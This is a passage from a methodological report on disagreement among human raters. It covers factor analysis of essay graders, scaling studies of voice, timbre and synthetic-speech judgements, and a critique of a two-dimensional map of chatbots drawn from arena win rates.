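The two panels differ in the second factor. Each table has a total variance of 4, one unit for each reader. The largest eigenvalue is 1.93 in both panels and reflects what all four readers share. The second is 1.49 in Alma's panel but 0.69 in the uniform one. The uniform panel's other two eigenvalues are also 0.69, so they give no evidence of grouping. After rotation, Alma and Boris have loadings of 0.84 on one factor and 0.065 on the other, and Chen and Dora have the reverse. These loadings reproduce the correlations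 in the table, since 0.84² + 0.065² gives 0.71 within each pair and 2 × 0.84 × 0.065 gives 0.11 between readers from different pairs.

The ETS figure of 0.31 was a median, not an average. In Alma's panel the median is 0.11, because four of the six pairs cross the divide. If the 53 readers had belonged to five schools of roughly equal size, about four in five pairs would have combined readers from different schools. The median would then mostly describe readers from different schools, who evidently still agreed to some extent.

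### Five names for five schools

To describe what the readers had written on the papers, the researchers took readers at random and wrote captions for their comments until no new types turned up. Broad (2003), in *To Tell the Truth*, quotes their account. After many changes they had 55 categories under seven headings: ideas, style, organisation, paragraphing, sentence structure, mechanics and verbal facility. They gave the five factors these names:

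| Factor | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Ideas | Relevance, clarity, quantity, development and persuasiveness |
| Form | Organisation and analysis |
| Flavour | Style, interest and sincerity |
| Mechanics | Particular errors in grammar, punctuation and the like |
| Wording | How the writer chooses and arranges words |

The factors came from correlations among grades, and the comments were used to interpret them. This gives the factors' names some independent support, because readers who graded alike could have commented on quite different things. It is still risky to treat a comment as the cause of a grade, because a reader may correct every comma in a paper and then grade it on its ideas. Thompson writes in *Criteria for Grading Student Writing Quality* that English teachers can agree consistently when they sort papers quickly by general impression, but that nobody knows which qualities decide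 the sorting.

Factor analysis can also produce groups by accident. *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (Torgerson and Green, 1950), an earlier ETS study, correlated the grades that 20 readers gave 38 essays. It found a large general factor, which indicates considerable agreement, and three weak group factors that might have been schools of thought or "chance groupings". When two readers' standards are unrelated, the correlation between their grades typically differs from 0 by about 0.16 with 38 essays and about 0.06 with 300. The five schools of 1961 are therefore much less likely to be accidents, although choosing the number of factors and their rotation still takes judgement. A useful check is to factor two halves of the papers separately and see whether the same readers group together both times.

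The schools probably differed mostly in how much weight they gave each quality. Hardly anyone prefers a paper because it has more spelling mistakes, and the agreement on general merit suggests that many readers valued the same qualities to different degrees. Flavour is the quality readers are most likely to have judged in opposite directions, since a confession that seems sincere to one reader may seem gushing to another.

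Differences in the weight readers give to each quality can still reverse a ranking when papers that are strong in one quality are weak in another. *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985* (Haswell and Elliot, 2019) describes a British study from 1939–40 in which B. M. D. Cast analysed the marks that 12 teachers gave to compositions by 40 schoolgirls. Cast described two types of writer. "Fluent" writers were imaginative and well informed but careless in spelling and grammar, and "precise" writers were slow and careful with little verbal ease. A reader from the ideas school would tend to rank the fluent writers first, while a reader from the mechanics school would tend to favour the precise ones. If every well-argued paper were also well spelled, the two readers would produce nearly the same ranking and a researcher could not tell them apart.

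### Profession and school

Diederich and colleagues found that readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another. Members of a profession with its own distinctive standard would normally agree best with each other, so profession was probably a poor guide to a reader's school. In Helm and Tucker's colour study, by contrast, the diagnoses matched the observers' positions exactly.

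The comparison does not rule out a weaker link between profession and school. The English teachers may have graded more consistently than everyone else, which would raise their correlations with all the other fields. Lawyers could then lean towards one school and still correlate better with the English teachers than with other lawyers. An analyst can correct for such differences in reliability if the readers have graded some papers twice.

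The panel was also too small to establish a mild tendency for a field to favor one school. It had fifty-three readers in six fields, or about nine per field. If nine readers fall at random into five equally large schools, there is about a 42% chance that four or more land in the same one. Across six fields, at least one such cluster is almost certain. Finding that four of nine executives belong to the mechanics school, for example, would be weak evidence unless a second panel showed the same thing.

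Loadings are also a matter of degree, so a table that assigns every reader to one school hides those who follow two factors moderately or none closely. We also can't learn much about amateurs from a panel of distinguished professionals. The report discusses amateurs later, with the expert and lay readers of AI-written stories.

### Averaging readers or training them

Examiners handle disagreement between readers in two main ways. In what Haswell and Elliot call pooled-rater scoring, readers receive little or no training, and the examiners average several independent scores, however far apart they are. Four teachers scored each essay this way in a school entrance examination in Devon, England, that began in 1940 with about 2,500 pupils. The alternative, adjusted-rater scoring, uses scoring guides, sample essays with agreed scores, and thorough training. If two scores still differ too much,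 a senior reader may decide the score.

Averaging produces a dependable score surprisingly fast. If k readers correlate with one another at r, the standard formula for the reliability of their average is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.31 between readers, the average of four readers has a reliability of 0.64, and the average of 53 has 0.96. A second panel of 53 similar readers would produce almost the same averages, even if both panels contained the same five schools of thought. A pooled score can therefore be highly reliable even when the readers value different things. In 1936 the British psychologist Cyril Burt found pooled impressions more reliable than a single reader's marks, and he also recognised that readers may value the elements of an essay very differently.

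Training raises agreement between readers. Broad, a critic of scoring guides, grants that readers who use them can work fast and reach "impressively high correlations". He also credits the guides with helping to make it respectable to test students by having them write, because agreement between readers rose at a time, the 1960s, when educators were under pressure to use multiple-choice grammar questions instead. A published guide also lets students see the standards readers will apply. Broad dates modern writing assessment to the 1961 study, though Haswell and Elliot give an example of adjusted-rater scoring from 1946, also by Diederich.

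### Does training remove error or opinion?

Broad objects that guides achieve agreement by leaving things out. His example is a guide from the English departments of California State University, which says a superior essay must address the question thoughtfully, show depth, be well organised, be fully developed, and show control of diction and sentence variety with only minor flaws. These criteria cover most of what the ideas, form, wording and mechanics schools value. The guide does not mention interest or sincerity, so a reader from the flavour school who follows it has to set aside much of what she values.

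Broad's best evidence that this is a loss comes from the 1961 report itself. As he quotes it, grades differ because "competent readers with their diversity of background will genuinely differ in tastes and standards". If that is right, training removes real differences in taste and standards as well as mistakes. Broad describes a double bind. If a guide succeeds in narrowing the readers' criteria, they judge students by values other than those their teachers taught and graded by. If it fails, it misrepresents the criteria that readers actually use.

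Broad makes this argument in *What We Really Value*, a study of a university writing programme that graded without a guide. Participants named 89 kinds of criteria, of which 46 concerned the text, 22 concerned matters outside it and 21 were other influences on the decision. A five-line guide therefore leaves out much of what teachers talk about. However, the 89 criteria may not all affect grades independently, because people can give many names to the same impression. A fair examiner might also want to exclude some of the 21 other influences.

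The usual defence of training is fairness. *Theory Under Construction* recounts Edward White's argument that a test must be reliable to be fair, and Brian Huot and Michael Williamson's reply that this treats a technical issue as an ethical one. Readers can apply a bad standard consistently. Huot adds that training restores context more than it creates consensus, because examiners first remove the information about course and purpose that a teacher would normally use. He prefers to leave placement decisions to teachers who know the courses.

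White's point still has force. At a correlation of 0.31, a student's grade depends heavily on which reader grades the paper, and students would consider that unfair. But averaging the grades of several untrained readers also reduces this dependence, so the need for reliability doesn't by itself justify training. Averaging also applies an implicit standard, since a panel with many readers who emphasize mechanics will penalize spelling mistakes more. Examiners decide how much each quality counts either by writing a guide or by choosing the panel, and a guide at least makes that decision public.

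Haswell (2014) gives a different reply in *Paul B. Diederich?*, defending Diederich. Haswell had once criticised the 1961 study as reductive, but unpublished papers persuaded him that the field had misjudged Diederich. In his reading, the five factors and the scoring scale that Diederich published in 1966 were meant as a "common vocabulary" to help teachers resolve their differences, not as a way to give a paper a single score. Diederich disliked grades and at one point drafted a student profile with 97 items. The original report partly supports this reading. Its authors disclaimed any wish for near-unanimity, but they also described their study as a step towards closer agreement. The 1966 scale had eight criteria with fixed weights, which the user added up, so it was easy to use for the single scores that Haswell regrets. His reply partly clears Diederich but does not answer Broad's objection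 to the guides that others built.

Grades collected before training can help show whether training removed error or opinion, as the four invented readers illustrate. Suppose that training raises every correlation to 0.71. In the panel where all pairs began at 0.31, agreement has improved everywhere, as it would if the readers had been careless or unsure what the task was. In Alma's panel, agreement within each pair was already 0.71, and training has only raised agreement between the two pairs, so at least one pair has given up a standard that its members shared. The two panels look identical after training, and only the earlier grades can distinguish them. A developer who trains annotators on a detailed guide before collecting any judgements does not have those grades.

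## Trained and untrained listeners judging voices, tones and synthetic speech

Clinicians who treat voice disorders rate how rough, breathy or strained a patient's voice sounds. Like essay examiners, they often disagree, and they have never settled on a standard set of scales. Training should bring them together if they all hear the same qualities and differ only in care and vocabulary, but no set of scales will suit them all if they listen for different qualities. Kreiman and Gerratt (1996) investigated this in *The perceptual structure of pathologic voice quality* using similarity judgements, which don't require listeners to agree on what a quality is called.

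### Twelve experts and 160 disordered voices

Kreiman and Gerratt chose two-second recordings of a sustained "ah" from 80 women and 80 men with a wide range of diagnoses, from mild to severe. The twelve experts were mostly speech-language pathologists and ear, nose and throat doctors, and included Kreiman and Gerratt. Eight listened to the women's voices and eight to the men's, with four doing both. For each set, an expert rated all 3,160 pairs from 1 (extremely similar) to 7 (extremely different) and then rated 632 of them again. This took about 20 hours, in weekly one-hour sessions.

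The repeated pairs are valuable because they show how far an expert disagrees with herself:

| | Women's voices | Men's voices |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, same expert twice | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Correlation, two experts | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Within one point, same expert twice | 77% | 74% |
| Within one point, two experts | 65% | 60% |

(Two people answering at random would be within one point of each other about 39% of the time.)

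The disagreement looks dramatic when one counts individual pairs. All eight experts gave the same rating to only 0.4% of pairs, and for 14% of pairs their ratings covered at least six of the seven points. But even if two experts heard the voices identically, their ratings would not correlate perfectly, because neither is perfectly consistent. For two equally reliable listeners,

observed correlation = stable agreement × reliability

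where reliability is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. For the women's voices, 0.54 is 0.83 × 0.65, and for the men's, 0.50 is 0.79 × 0.63. The stable parts of two experts' judgements therefore correlated at roughly 0.8. That leaves room for real differences, but a good deal of the visible disagreement was inconsistency within each expert.

### A group map that describes few of its members

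Kreiman and Gerratt first fitted a common map with individual weights, as in INDSCAL, so differences in how experts weighted the dimensions should not have harmed the fit. They kept two dimensions, which accounted for only 36% of the variation in the ratings of women's voices and 41% for men's, with stress of about 0.5. The first dimension separated the severely disordered voices from the rest. The second divided the voices into clusters, but Kreiman and Gerratt could not hear what the voices in a cluster had in common.

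They then mapped each expert separately in two or three dimensions. These maps accounted for 56% to 83% of the variation for women's voices and 58% to 77% for men's. Separate maps always fit better because each has to fit only one person. But a two-dimensional map of 80 voices has about 157 free coordinates to fit 3,160 ratings, so the extra flexibility can explain only part of the improvement.

A map shared by a group of listeners can miss much of how nearly all of them judge. Suppose that eight listeners each judge half by severity and half by a quality that nobody else uses, such as breathiness or tremor. A two-dimensional group map has room for severity and one other quality, so it accounts for all the variation in one listener's judgements and half of it in the other seven's, or 56% overall. A separate two-dimensional map for each listener would account for all of it. Weighting the group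 map's dimensions differently for each listener can't make up for a dimension that the map lacks. A third dimension would fully account for one more listener's judgements but raise the total by only 6 points, so an analyst looking for a large improvement would probably stop at two.

For the men's voices, three of the eight real experts had maps with the milder voices in the middle and the severe ones in an arc around them. They put the 16 voices common to all three arcs in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. A fourth expert's map also had the severe voices around the outside, but in an order that correlated with the first three experts' at only about 0.3. The other four maps consisted of clusters. The group map's poor fit did not reveal the close agreement among the first three experts.

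No two voices shared a cluster on all eight maps. The experts agreed more on which voices to separate, with all eight separating the same 14% of pairs. On average, two experts agreed in putting 10.6% of pairs in the same cluster. If eight unrelated clusterings had that rate of overlap, all eight would separate the same pair only about 4% of the time, so the experts shared some basis for judging, most likely severity.

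Kreiman and Gerratt concluded that efforts to standardise the scales were unlikely to succeed. That may be too pessimistic for overall severity, where agreement is stable at roughly 0.8, but it seems right for finer qualities. They proposed that a listener adjust a speech synthesiser until it matches the patient's voice. The settings would record what that listener hears without a rating scale and without assuming that other listeners hear the same.

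### Tidy maps from small sets

Earlier studies had mapped disordered voices successfully, but each used only 15 to 31 voices, and pitch was the only dimension that all the maps shared. Kreiman and Gerratt suspected that the small samples were responsible. They drew four random samples of 15 voices from their own sets and fitted a group map to each sample, using their existing ratings.

The maps now accounted for 86% to 90% of the variation, and every dimension matched something measurable, such as pitch or irregular vibration of the vocal folds. But each of the four maps had a different interpretation, and the voices' positions mostly had little relation to their positions on the full maps. Only about 65% of the variation in an expert's ratings was repeatable, so a map that accounts for nearly 90% of the variation is probably fitting some noise. Ordinal scaling makes this easier because it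 can adjust the ratings to improve the fit.

This is a serious warning for anyone mapping judgements of AI outputs. Comparing ten or fifteen answers in pairs takes little work, and the resulting map will usually look clear. A researcher can check it by mapping a second random set of answers and seeing whether the same dimensions appear again.

### Clinicians and untrained listeners

The 1996 study can't show how training affected its listeners, because all of them were experts. *Listener Experience and Perception of Voice Quality* (Kreiman, Gerratt and Precoda, 1990) compared five clinicians with five untrained listeners and found that the two groups attended to different aspects of the voices. The untrained listeners judged in similar ways, while the clinicians differed substantially from one another. Training apparently didn't give the clinicians a common standard, and it may have increased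 their differences. Perhaps people begin with a few obvious cues, such as pitch, and then acquire habits that depend on their teachers and patients. Each group had only five people, so the finding needs support from other studies.

In *Individual Differences in Voice Quality Perception*, Kreiman, Gerratt and colleagues (1992) mapped the judgments of ten expert and six untrained listeners separately. Correlations between listeners were low, but each listener judged the voices in a reliable and meaningful way. Listeners differed more over disordered voices than normal ones, because the normal voices were acoustically much more alike and offered fewer features to disagree about. The amount of disagreement in a study therefore depends partly on the items, so annotators who agree about short factual answers may still disagree about poems.

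*A Multidimensional Scaling Study of Voice Quality in Females* (Gelfer, 1993) used 20 voices and found five dimensions for speech pathologists but two for untrained listeners. The pathologists' dimensions were pitch, loudness, variability, voice quality, and a mixture of the speaker's age and the length of the recording. Trained listeners may hear more dimensions, or untrained listeners may hear just as many but rate less consistently, which can hide the weaker dimensions. Repeated ratings would help separate these explanations.

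Differences in reliability matter for any comparison of experts with novices. Suppose two experts each have a reliability of 0.9 and their stable judgements correlate at 0.7. Their ratings will then correlate at 0.63. Two novices whose stable judgements correlate at 0.9, but who each have a reliability of only 0.6, will produce ratings that correlate at 0.54. The experts appear to agree more, although they hear the voices less alike. A developer who replaces crowd workers with specialists because the specialists' labels agree better could therefore be choosing people whose opinions differ more.

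### Musicians and non-musicians compare timbres

Timbre is what distinguishes two sounds of the same pitch, loudness and duration. For *Perceptual scaling of synthesized musical timbres*, McAdams, Winsberg and colleagues (1995) recruited 24 professional musicians, 46 amateurs and 28 non-musicians, enough to look for groups of listeners without defining the groups in advance. Each listener rated the dissimilarity of all 153 pairs of 18 synthesised sounds once, on a nine-point scale. Twelve sounds imitated instruments and six were hybrids, such as the "guitarnet", a cross between a guitar and a clarinet.

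INDSCAL would need three weights for every listener on a three-dimensional map, or 264 weights for 88 listeners, and analysts rarely interpret so many individually. McAdams and colleagues used CLASCAL, a method that Winsberg and De Soete published in 1993. It assumes that every listener belongs to one of a few latent classes and gives each class a single set of weights, so five classes need only 15. In the extended version, the squared distance between sounds i and j for class t is

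d²(i, j, t) = Σᵣ w(t, r) × (x(i, r) − x(j, r))² + v(t) × (s(i) + s(j))

The first part is INDSCAL's formula with classes in place of raters. In the second part, s(i) is the specificity of sound i, which allows for a feature that no other sound has, and v(t) is the weight that the class gives to such features. A harpsichord note, for example, ends with a small clunk as part of the mechanism falls back. Without specificities, the program would have to distort the common dimensions to separate the harpsichord from the other sounds. A chatbot answer with one absurd mistake might also need a specificity.

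### Finding the classes

The program has to find the classes and their weights together. It alternates between estimating how probable it is that each listener belongs to each class and re-estimating the map and weights from those probabilities. The probability of membership comes from Bayes' theorem. If 40% of listeners belong to class A and 60% to class B, and Mia's ratings are nine times as probable under A's weights, the probability that she belongs to A is

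0.4 × 9 / (0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.86

More classes always allow a closer fit, and the usual statistical tests are not valid for deciding how many to keep. McAdams and colleagues used simulation instead:

1. Fit the model with T classes and with T + 1, and note how much the extra class improves the fit.
2. Use the fitted T-class model to generate artificial ratings. These contain T classes by construction.
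3. Fit both models to the artificial ratings and again note the improvement. Repeat this many times (they chose about 250).
4. Accept the extra class only if it improves the fit to the real ratings more than it does in 95% of the artificial sets.

This led them to five classes. To choose the number of dimensions and decide whether to include specificities, they used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a model for each quantity it can adjust:

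BIC = −2 log L + q × log n

Here L is the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed ratings under the model, q is the number of adjustable quantities and n is the number of ratings. A lower BIC is better. The model with six dimensions and no specificities scored 42,716, and the model with three dimensions and specificities scored 42,835. McAdams and colleagues preferred the second model because its dimensions were easier to interpret, and they described its score as close to the best, although a gap of 119 is large by the usual standards for BIC.

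The scores themselves may also be unreliable. The seven-dimensional model fitted worse than the six-dimensional one, which should be impossible because a program can always leave the seventh dimension empty. The search must have stopped before reaching the best solution. A second criterion, AIC, favoured replacing the map with a separate average for each pair of sounds in each class. McAdams and colleagues took this to mean that the data were noisy. But those averages use 680 more adjustable quantities than the chosen model, which should raise 2 log L by about 680 if they fit only independent noise. It rose by about 2,650, so the ratings probably contained regular patterns that the map missed.

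### Whether the classes followed training

The three dimensions corresponded to how quickly a sound begins, how bright it is (the balance of high and low frequencies), and how much its spectrum changes over time. The classes weighted them as follows:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1.14 | 0.81 | 1.05 | 1.24 | 0.76 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.69 | 1.77 | 0.44 | 1.15 |
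| Change over time | 1.18 | 0.73 | 1.22 | 0.51 | 1.36 |
| Unique features | 1.72 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 1.09 | 0.88 |

Most listeners belonged to classes 1 and 2. McAdams and colleagues attribute the difference between these classes mainly to how they used the rating scale, since one gave an average rating of 4.0 and the other 5.5. Classes 3 and 4 better illustrate a difference in weights. The harpsichord and the vibraphone both start abruptly but differ in brightness, while the French horn and the harp differ mostly in attack. For class 3, the distances calculated from the published positions and weights are 6.6 for the first pair and 6.7 for the second, so its members found the two pairs about equally different. For class 4, the distances are 4.3 and 7.3.

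For 68 of the 88 listeners in the analysis, the probability of belonging to one class was above 95%, but classes can produce such probabilities even when they are close together. If a listener's 153 ratings are on average 2% more probable under one class than another, the combined odds are about 21 to 1, or a probability of 95%. The calculation also treats the ratings as independent and all listeners as equally precise, but the musicians were more precise, so some classes could partly reflect how carefully people rated.

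McAdams and colleagues found no clear relation between a listener's class and their musical training, years of playing, or how much music they played or heard. But the musicians gave more precise and coherent judgements than the other two groups. Training apparently made listeners more consistent without determining which qualities they weighted most.

This conclusion is less secure for the non-musicians, because the analysis excluded many of them. Before fitting the model, the researchers removed ten listeners whose ratings did not resemble the rest. One was a music student who had probably used the scale backwards. The other nine were non-musicians, nearly a third of that group. Three more non-musicians could not be assigned to any class, which left 16 of the original 28. A separate map of the nine had one common dimension, brightness, and strong specificities. McAdams and colleagues concluded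 that these listeners had not judged systematically by shared qualities. But some may have judged largely by brightness, and a study of training should keep listeners who differ in the dimensions they use. Each pair was rated only once, so the data cannot show which explanation is right.

More specific experience may have a larger effect. McAdams and colleagues describe a 1993 study in which Serafini compared Western musicians who had played in a Javanese gamelan, an ensemble of mainly gongs and metallophones, with Western musicians who had not. When listening to melodies on gamelan instruments, those with gamelan experience concentrated on the attack of the notes, while the others gave equal weight to attack and loudness. The two groups did not differ on single notes. A general label such as "musician" or "expert" may therefore be too broad to predict how someone judges, even when experience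 with the particular material matters.

### Mapping the naturalness of synthetic speech

Mayo, Clark and King (2005), in *Multidimensional scaling of listener responses to synthetic speech*, applied MDS to judgments of eight sentences produced by Festival, a system that builds speech from fragments of recordings. Eight listeners heard every pair of sentences six times and said whether the two were similar or different in naturalness. The researchers counted the "different" answers for each pair across all listeners and used the counts to map the sentences in three dimensions.

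Two of the most natural sentences formed one cluster, two with severe errors of rhythm or intonation formed another, and two with badly chosen or badly joined fragments formed a third. Although Mayo and colleagues had asked about a single quality, the listeners evidently responded to at least two kinds of flaw.

The excellent fit, with a stress of 0.05, is poor evidence that three dimensions were right, because a three-dimensional map of eight points has 18 free coordinates and there were only 28 dissimilarities to fit. Kreiman and Gerratt cite a guideline of at least six items per dimension, so three dimensions would require at least 18 sentences. Mayo and colleagues called their work a pilot study, and they named the flaws by listening to the sentences themselves.

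They also pooled all 48 judgements of each pair, although each listener's six repeats could have separated disagreement from inconsistency.

In *Hierarchy of Variation in Natural Speech*, a request to fellow linguists, Mayo (2008) reported that the cues to naturalness form a hierarchy, with some influencing listeners more than others. Mayo, Clark and King returned to the subject in a 2011 article. A hierarchy for listeners as a group does not show whether every listener has the same hierarchy.

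Janska and Clark (2010), in *Native and non-native speaker judgements on the quality of synthesized speech*, found that native and non-native speakers could both tell natural speech from the best synthetic examples. The two groups generally behaved similarly but could react differently to particular flaws. Non-native speakers' judgements also varied more. Because these speakers may have different first languages, the extra variation could reflect differences between them as well as inconsistency within each person.

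### Five ratings that predict the overall choice

A recent study of synthetic speech seems to point the other way. In *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) wanted to train an automatic judge that explains its preferences. Twenty native Japanese speakers who also understood English heard an English recording and two Japanese versions of it. They chose the better version overall, then chose the better one or declared a tie on each of five dimensions: resemblance to the speaker, emotion, timing, pronunciation, and freedom from audio faults. Most comparisons had three listeners.

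To see how well the five dimensions account for the overall choice, Huo and colleagues scored each dimension as (votes for A − votes for B) / number of listeners and added up the five scores. The sum predicted the majority's overall choice in 93.0% of 302 comparisons. A more flexible model, which could weight the dimensions differently, did no better, at 92.1%. This doesn't necessarily mean that the listeners weighted the five dimensions alike.

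The result does not support this, because both the ratings and the choices are pooled. Suppose three listeners agree that A has better timing and emotion, that B has better pronunciation, and that nothing else differs. One cares only about timing, one only about emotion and one only about pronunciation, so they vote A, A and B. The sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which correctly predicts a majority for A, although none of the three weights the dimensions equally. Three listeners who did weight them equally would all vote for A, so the prediction would again be right and only the split of the votes would differ. The flexible model has the same limitation because it estimates one set of weights for the whole panel.

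Many comparisons could not have shown whether listeners weighted the dimensions differently. Huo and colleagues built the pairs to vary on a target dimension, and listeners chose "tie" for 55% of the dimension ratings in the test set. When one version has better timing and the two tie on everything else, everyone who cares about timing at all will prefer it. Listeners also picked the overall winner first, and some may then have rated its separate qualities to match, which could also have hidden differences in weights.

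About 40% of the 302 comparisons ended in a 2–1 vote. Stable differences in how listeners weight the dimensions could produce such splits, but so could chance. The share would be the same if every listener had an 84% chance of picking the better version. The sum of the five dimensions did less well for Spanish, at 82.6% of 293 comparisons, and listeners also agreed less there. Huo and colleagues do not claim that the five dimensions are complete or that their sum causes the overall preference.

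Their data could take the question further, because all 20 listeners judged the same 30 comparisons. An analyst could predict each listener's overall choices from that listener's own ratings and see whether the weights differ between listeners. Thirty choices per listener are too few to estimate five weights well, so a more realistic start would be to correlate the listeners' choices with each other, as the ETS researchers did with essay grades.

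## A map of seventeen chatbots drawn from crowd votes

An analyst can compare the Japanese listeners with one another because the data record who made each choice. Public chatbot sites collect far more votes but record much less about the voters. In 2024 two researchers reported in *Frontiers in Social Psychology* that they had recovered the dimensions of people's preferences from such votes alone, in an early application of MDS to chatbots. The models they studied are all obsolete now, but the inference is worth testing because an analyst could draw the same kind of map from any large set of preference labels.

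The votes came from LM Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, where visitors type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The researchers kept 22,056 votes on English-language conversations from 24 April to 22 May 2023, all cast before the voter saw the models' names. The 17 models ranged from GPT-4 to weak early open models such as Dolly and the original Llama.

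### From win rates to warmth and competence

The researchers had no similarity judgements, so they used win rates. The dissimilarity between two models was the winner's share of their contests minus 0.5. GPT-4 won 55% of its contests with Claude-v1, which gives 0.05, and 92% with Llama, which gives 0.42. Two models that each won half of their contests with each other had a dissimilarity of 0 and belonged at the same point on the map.

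A metric MDS, which treats the dissimilarities as exact quantities, had a stress of 0.27 in one dimension and 0.22 in two. A third dimension lowered the stress by only 0.01, so the researchers kept two. The squared correlation between the map distances and the dissimilarities was 89%. The researchers concluded that a single quality score loses information about why people prefer some models to others.

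They named the dimensions by property fitting. For competence, they used six public benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, whose correlations with the map ranged from 0.55 to 0.89 and averaged 0.79. For warmth, they used text classifiers and word counts to score the models' own replies on ten measures, such as politeness, gratitude and caring. These correlations were weaker, ranging from 0.20 to 0.58 and averaging 0.40.

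Warmth and competence had no clear linear relation (r = −0.25, p = 0.34) but followed a curve, with the warmest models in the middle of the competence range. The researchers noted that psychologists find the same two dimensions, and a similar curve, when people judge each other.

### How a single scale bends into two dimensions

That curve could have another cause. Suppose that every voter follows the same Bradley–Terry model, so the chatbots differ on one scale and nothing else. A win rate cannot exceed 100%, so the dissimilarity levels off below 0.5 however far apart two models are. Five imaginary models with scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 illustrate the consequences. (The example is an original calculation and does not come from the chatbot study.)

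| Score gap | Win rate | Dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.231 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.381 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.453 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.482 |

On a straight line with neighbours 0.231 apart, the best and worst models would be 0.924 apart. Their dissimilarity is only 0.482, so the line has to bend to bring its ends closer together, and a bent line needs a second dimension. Classical scaling gives eigenvalues of about 0.173, 0.066, 0.016 and 0.004. The second axis takes about 26% of the total, and the models' positions are as follows:

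| Model's score | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1 | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 0.18 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The first axis orders the models by quality. The second separates the best and worst models from the average ones, but the best and worst share no trait that the average ones lack. An analyst would still look for one, because the stress values seem to be strong evidence for two dimensions. The best one-dimensional map has a stress of 0.21, and a second dimension lowers it to 0.06 or less.

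Statisticians call this pattern a horseshoe, and psychologists call it the Guttman effect. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) explain it mathematically in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*. They place points at equal intervals along a line and use the dissimilarity 1 − exp(−distance), which is accurate for near neighbours and levels off for distant ones. With many points, the first axis of the map approaches a sine curve, rising steadily along the line, and the second approaches a cosine, which peaks in the middle and falls towards both ends. Plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe. The win-rate curve has a different formula but levels off in the same way, and the five models form the same shape.

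Converting each win rate p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), before scaling removes this artefact. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds equal the score gap, so the five models' dissimilarities become 1, 2, 3 and 4, and scaling places the models on a straight line, with a single non-zero eigenvalue. Adding half a vote to each side keeps the log-odds finite when a model wins every vote.

### Whether the chatbots needed a second dimension

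The five-model example shows only that the chatbots' curve could be an artefact. But the researchers published all 136 dissimilarities, so we can check how far a single scale accounts for them. The calculations below are also original to this report.

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 69% of the time, and GPT-3.5 beat Llama 86% of the time. These are log-odds of 0.80 and 1.82. If one scale is enough, GPT-4's log-odds against Llama should be their sum, 2.62, which is a win rate of 93%. The recorded rate was 92%. The same calculation can be made through 14 of the 15 models other than GPT-4 and Llama, and the predicted win rates all fall between 88% and 94%. The fifteenth, Claude-instant, won every recorded contest with Llama, so its log-odds are infinite. If distance is instead measured as the win rate minus 0.5, the figures do not add up, because 0.19 plus 0.36 is 0.55, well above the observed 0.42.

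Placing the chatbots along a single line fits the raw dissimilarities nearly as well as the published two-dimensional map. Distances along the best-fitting line have a squared correlation of about 87% with the dissimilarities, compared with 89% for the map. The line's stress is 0.21 by Kruskal's formula, slightly below the 0.22 that the researchers reported for two dimensions. Adding a dimension should never raise the stress, so either the researchers used another formula or their search stopped too early.

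Some of the line's errors are what levelling off would produce. The line puts GPT-4 too close to GPT-3.5 (0.09 instead of 0.19) and too far from Llama (0.49 instead of 0.42). Many of the other errors are probably due to chance. The average pair of models had about 162 votes, but Claude-instant had only 381 votes in total, or about 24 per opponent, and Vicuna-7B had 426. With 24 votes, a win rate has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points. The 31 pairs that include either of these models account for about half of the line's squared error. If each model's votes were spread evenly over its opponents, sampling error alone would produce roughly as much squared error as the line has. A second dimension could still exist, but the fall in stress isn't good evidence for one.

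The property fits are weaker evidence than their correlations suggest. With 17 models and two axes, a property made of random numbers has an average correlation of 0.32 with the map, and one in twenty such properties exceeds 0.59. Five of the six benchmarks pass that threshold, so competence does appear on the map, but it would also appear if there were only one scale of quality. None of the ten warmth measures passes it. All ten point in the same direction, which unrelated properties would rarely do, but measures of gratitude, joy and politeness overlap, so they count as fewer than ten pieces of evidence.

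The warmth measures have the advantage of coming from the models' replies rather than from the votes. PaLM 2, fifth in the researchers' list, scored highest of all 17 models on five of the ten measures. Claude-v1, in second place, scored lowest on four, and Llama, in last place, scored lowest on three. The weakest and some of the strongest models of 2023 may therefore have written less warmly than those in between. But if warmth peaked among average models, it would correlate with a horseshoe's second axis even if no voter cared about it. To show that voters responded to warmth, a researcher would need to compare replies of similar competence that differ in warmth.

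Dissimilarities from the first turn of a conversation correlated at 0.57 with those from later turns. This suggests that the win rates were fairly stable, but a single scale of quality would also produce stable win rates.

### Equal win rates without similar answers

A more basic problem is that a win rate measures which of two models people prefer, not how different the models are. In the published table, Claude-instant and GPT-3.5 have a dissimilarity of 0.00. Voters might have found the two models' answers similar, or half the voters might have liked a quality in one model's answers that the other half disliked.

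An even split can also hide a difference that voters overlook. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because two answers are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is difficult to see. If one answer contains a subtle factual error and voters judge mainly by fluency, the votes may split 50–50 although the answers differ greatly in quality. Votes alone cannot separate these cases, but other measurements, such as response times, may help. In 31,854 judgements of which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, people averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. That was a perceptual task, so it is unclear how far response times would help with chatbot answers.

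Very similar models can also have more lopsided win rates than their scores predict. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million arena votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. They set the log-odds between two models to k times their Bradley–Terry score gap and let k vary with how closely the models are related. For unrelated models, k is 1 by definition. It was 1.12 for models from the same lab, 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.37 for versions of one model. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%.

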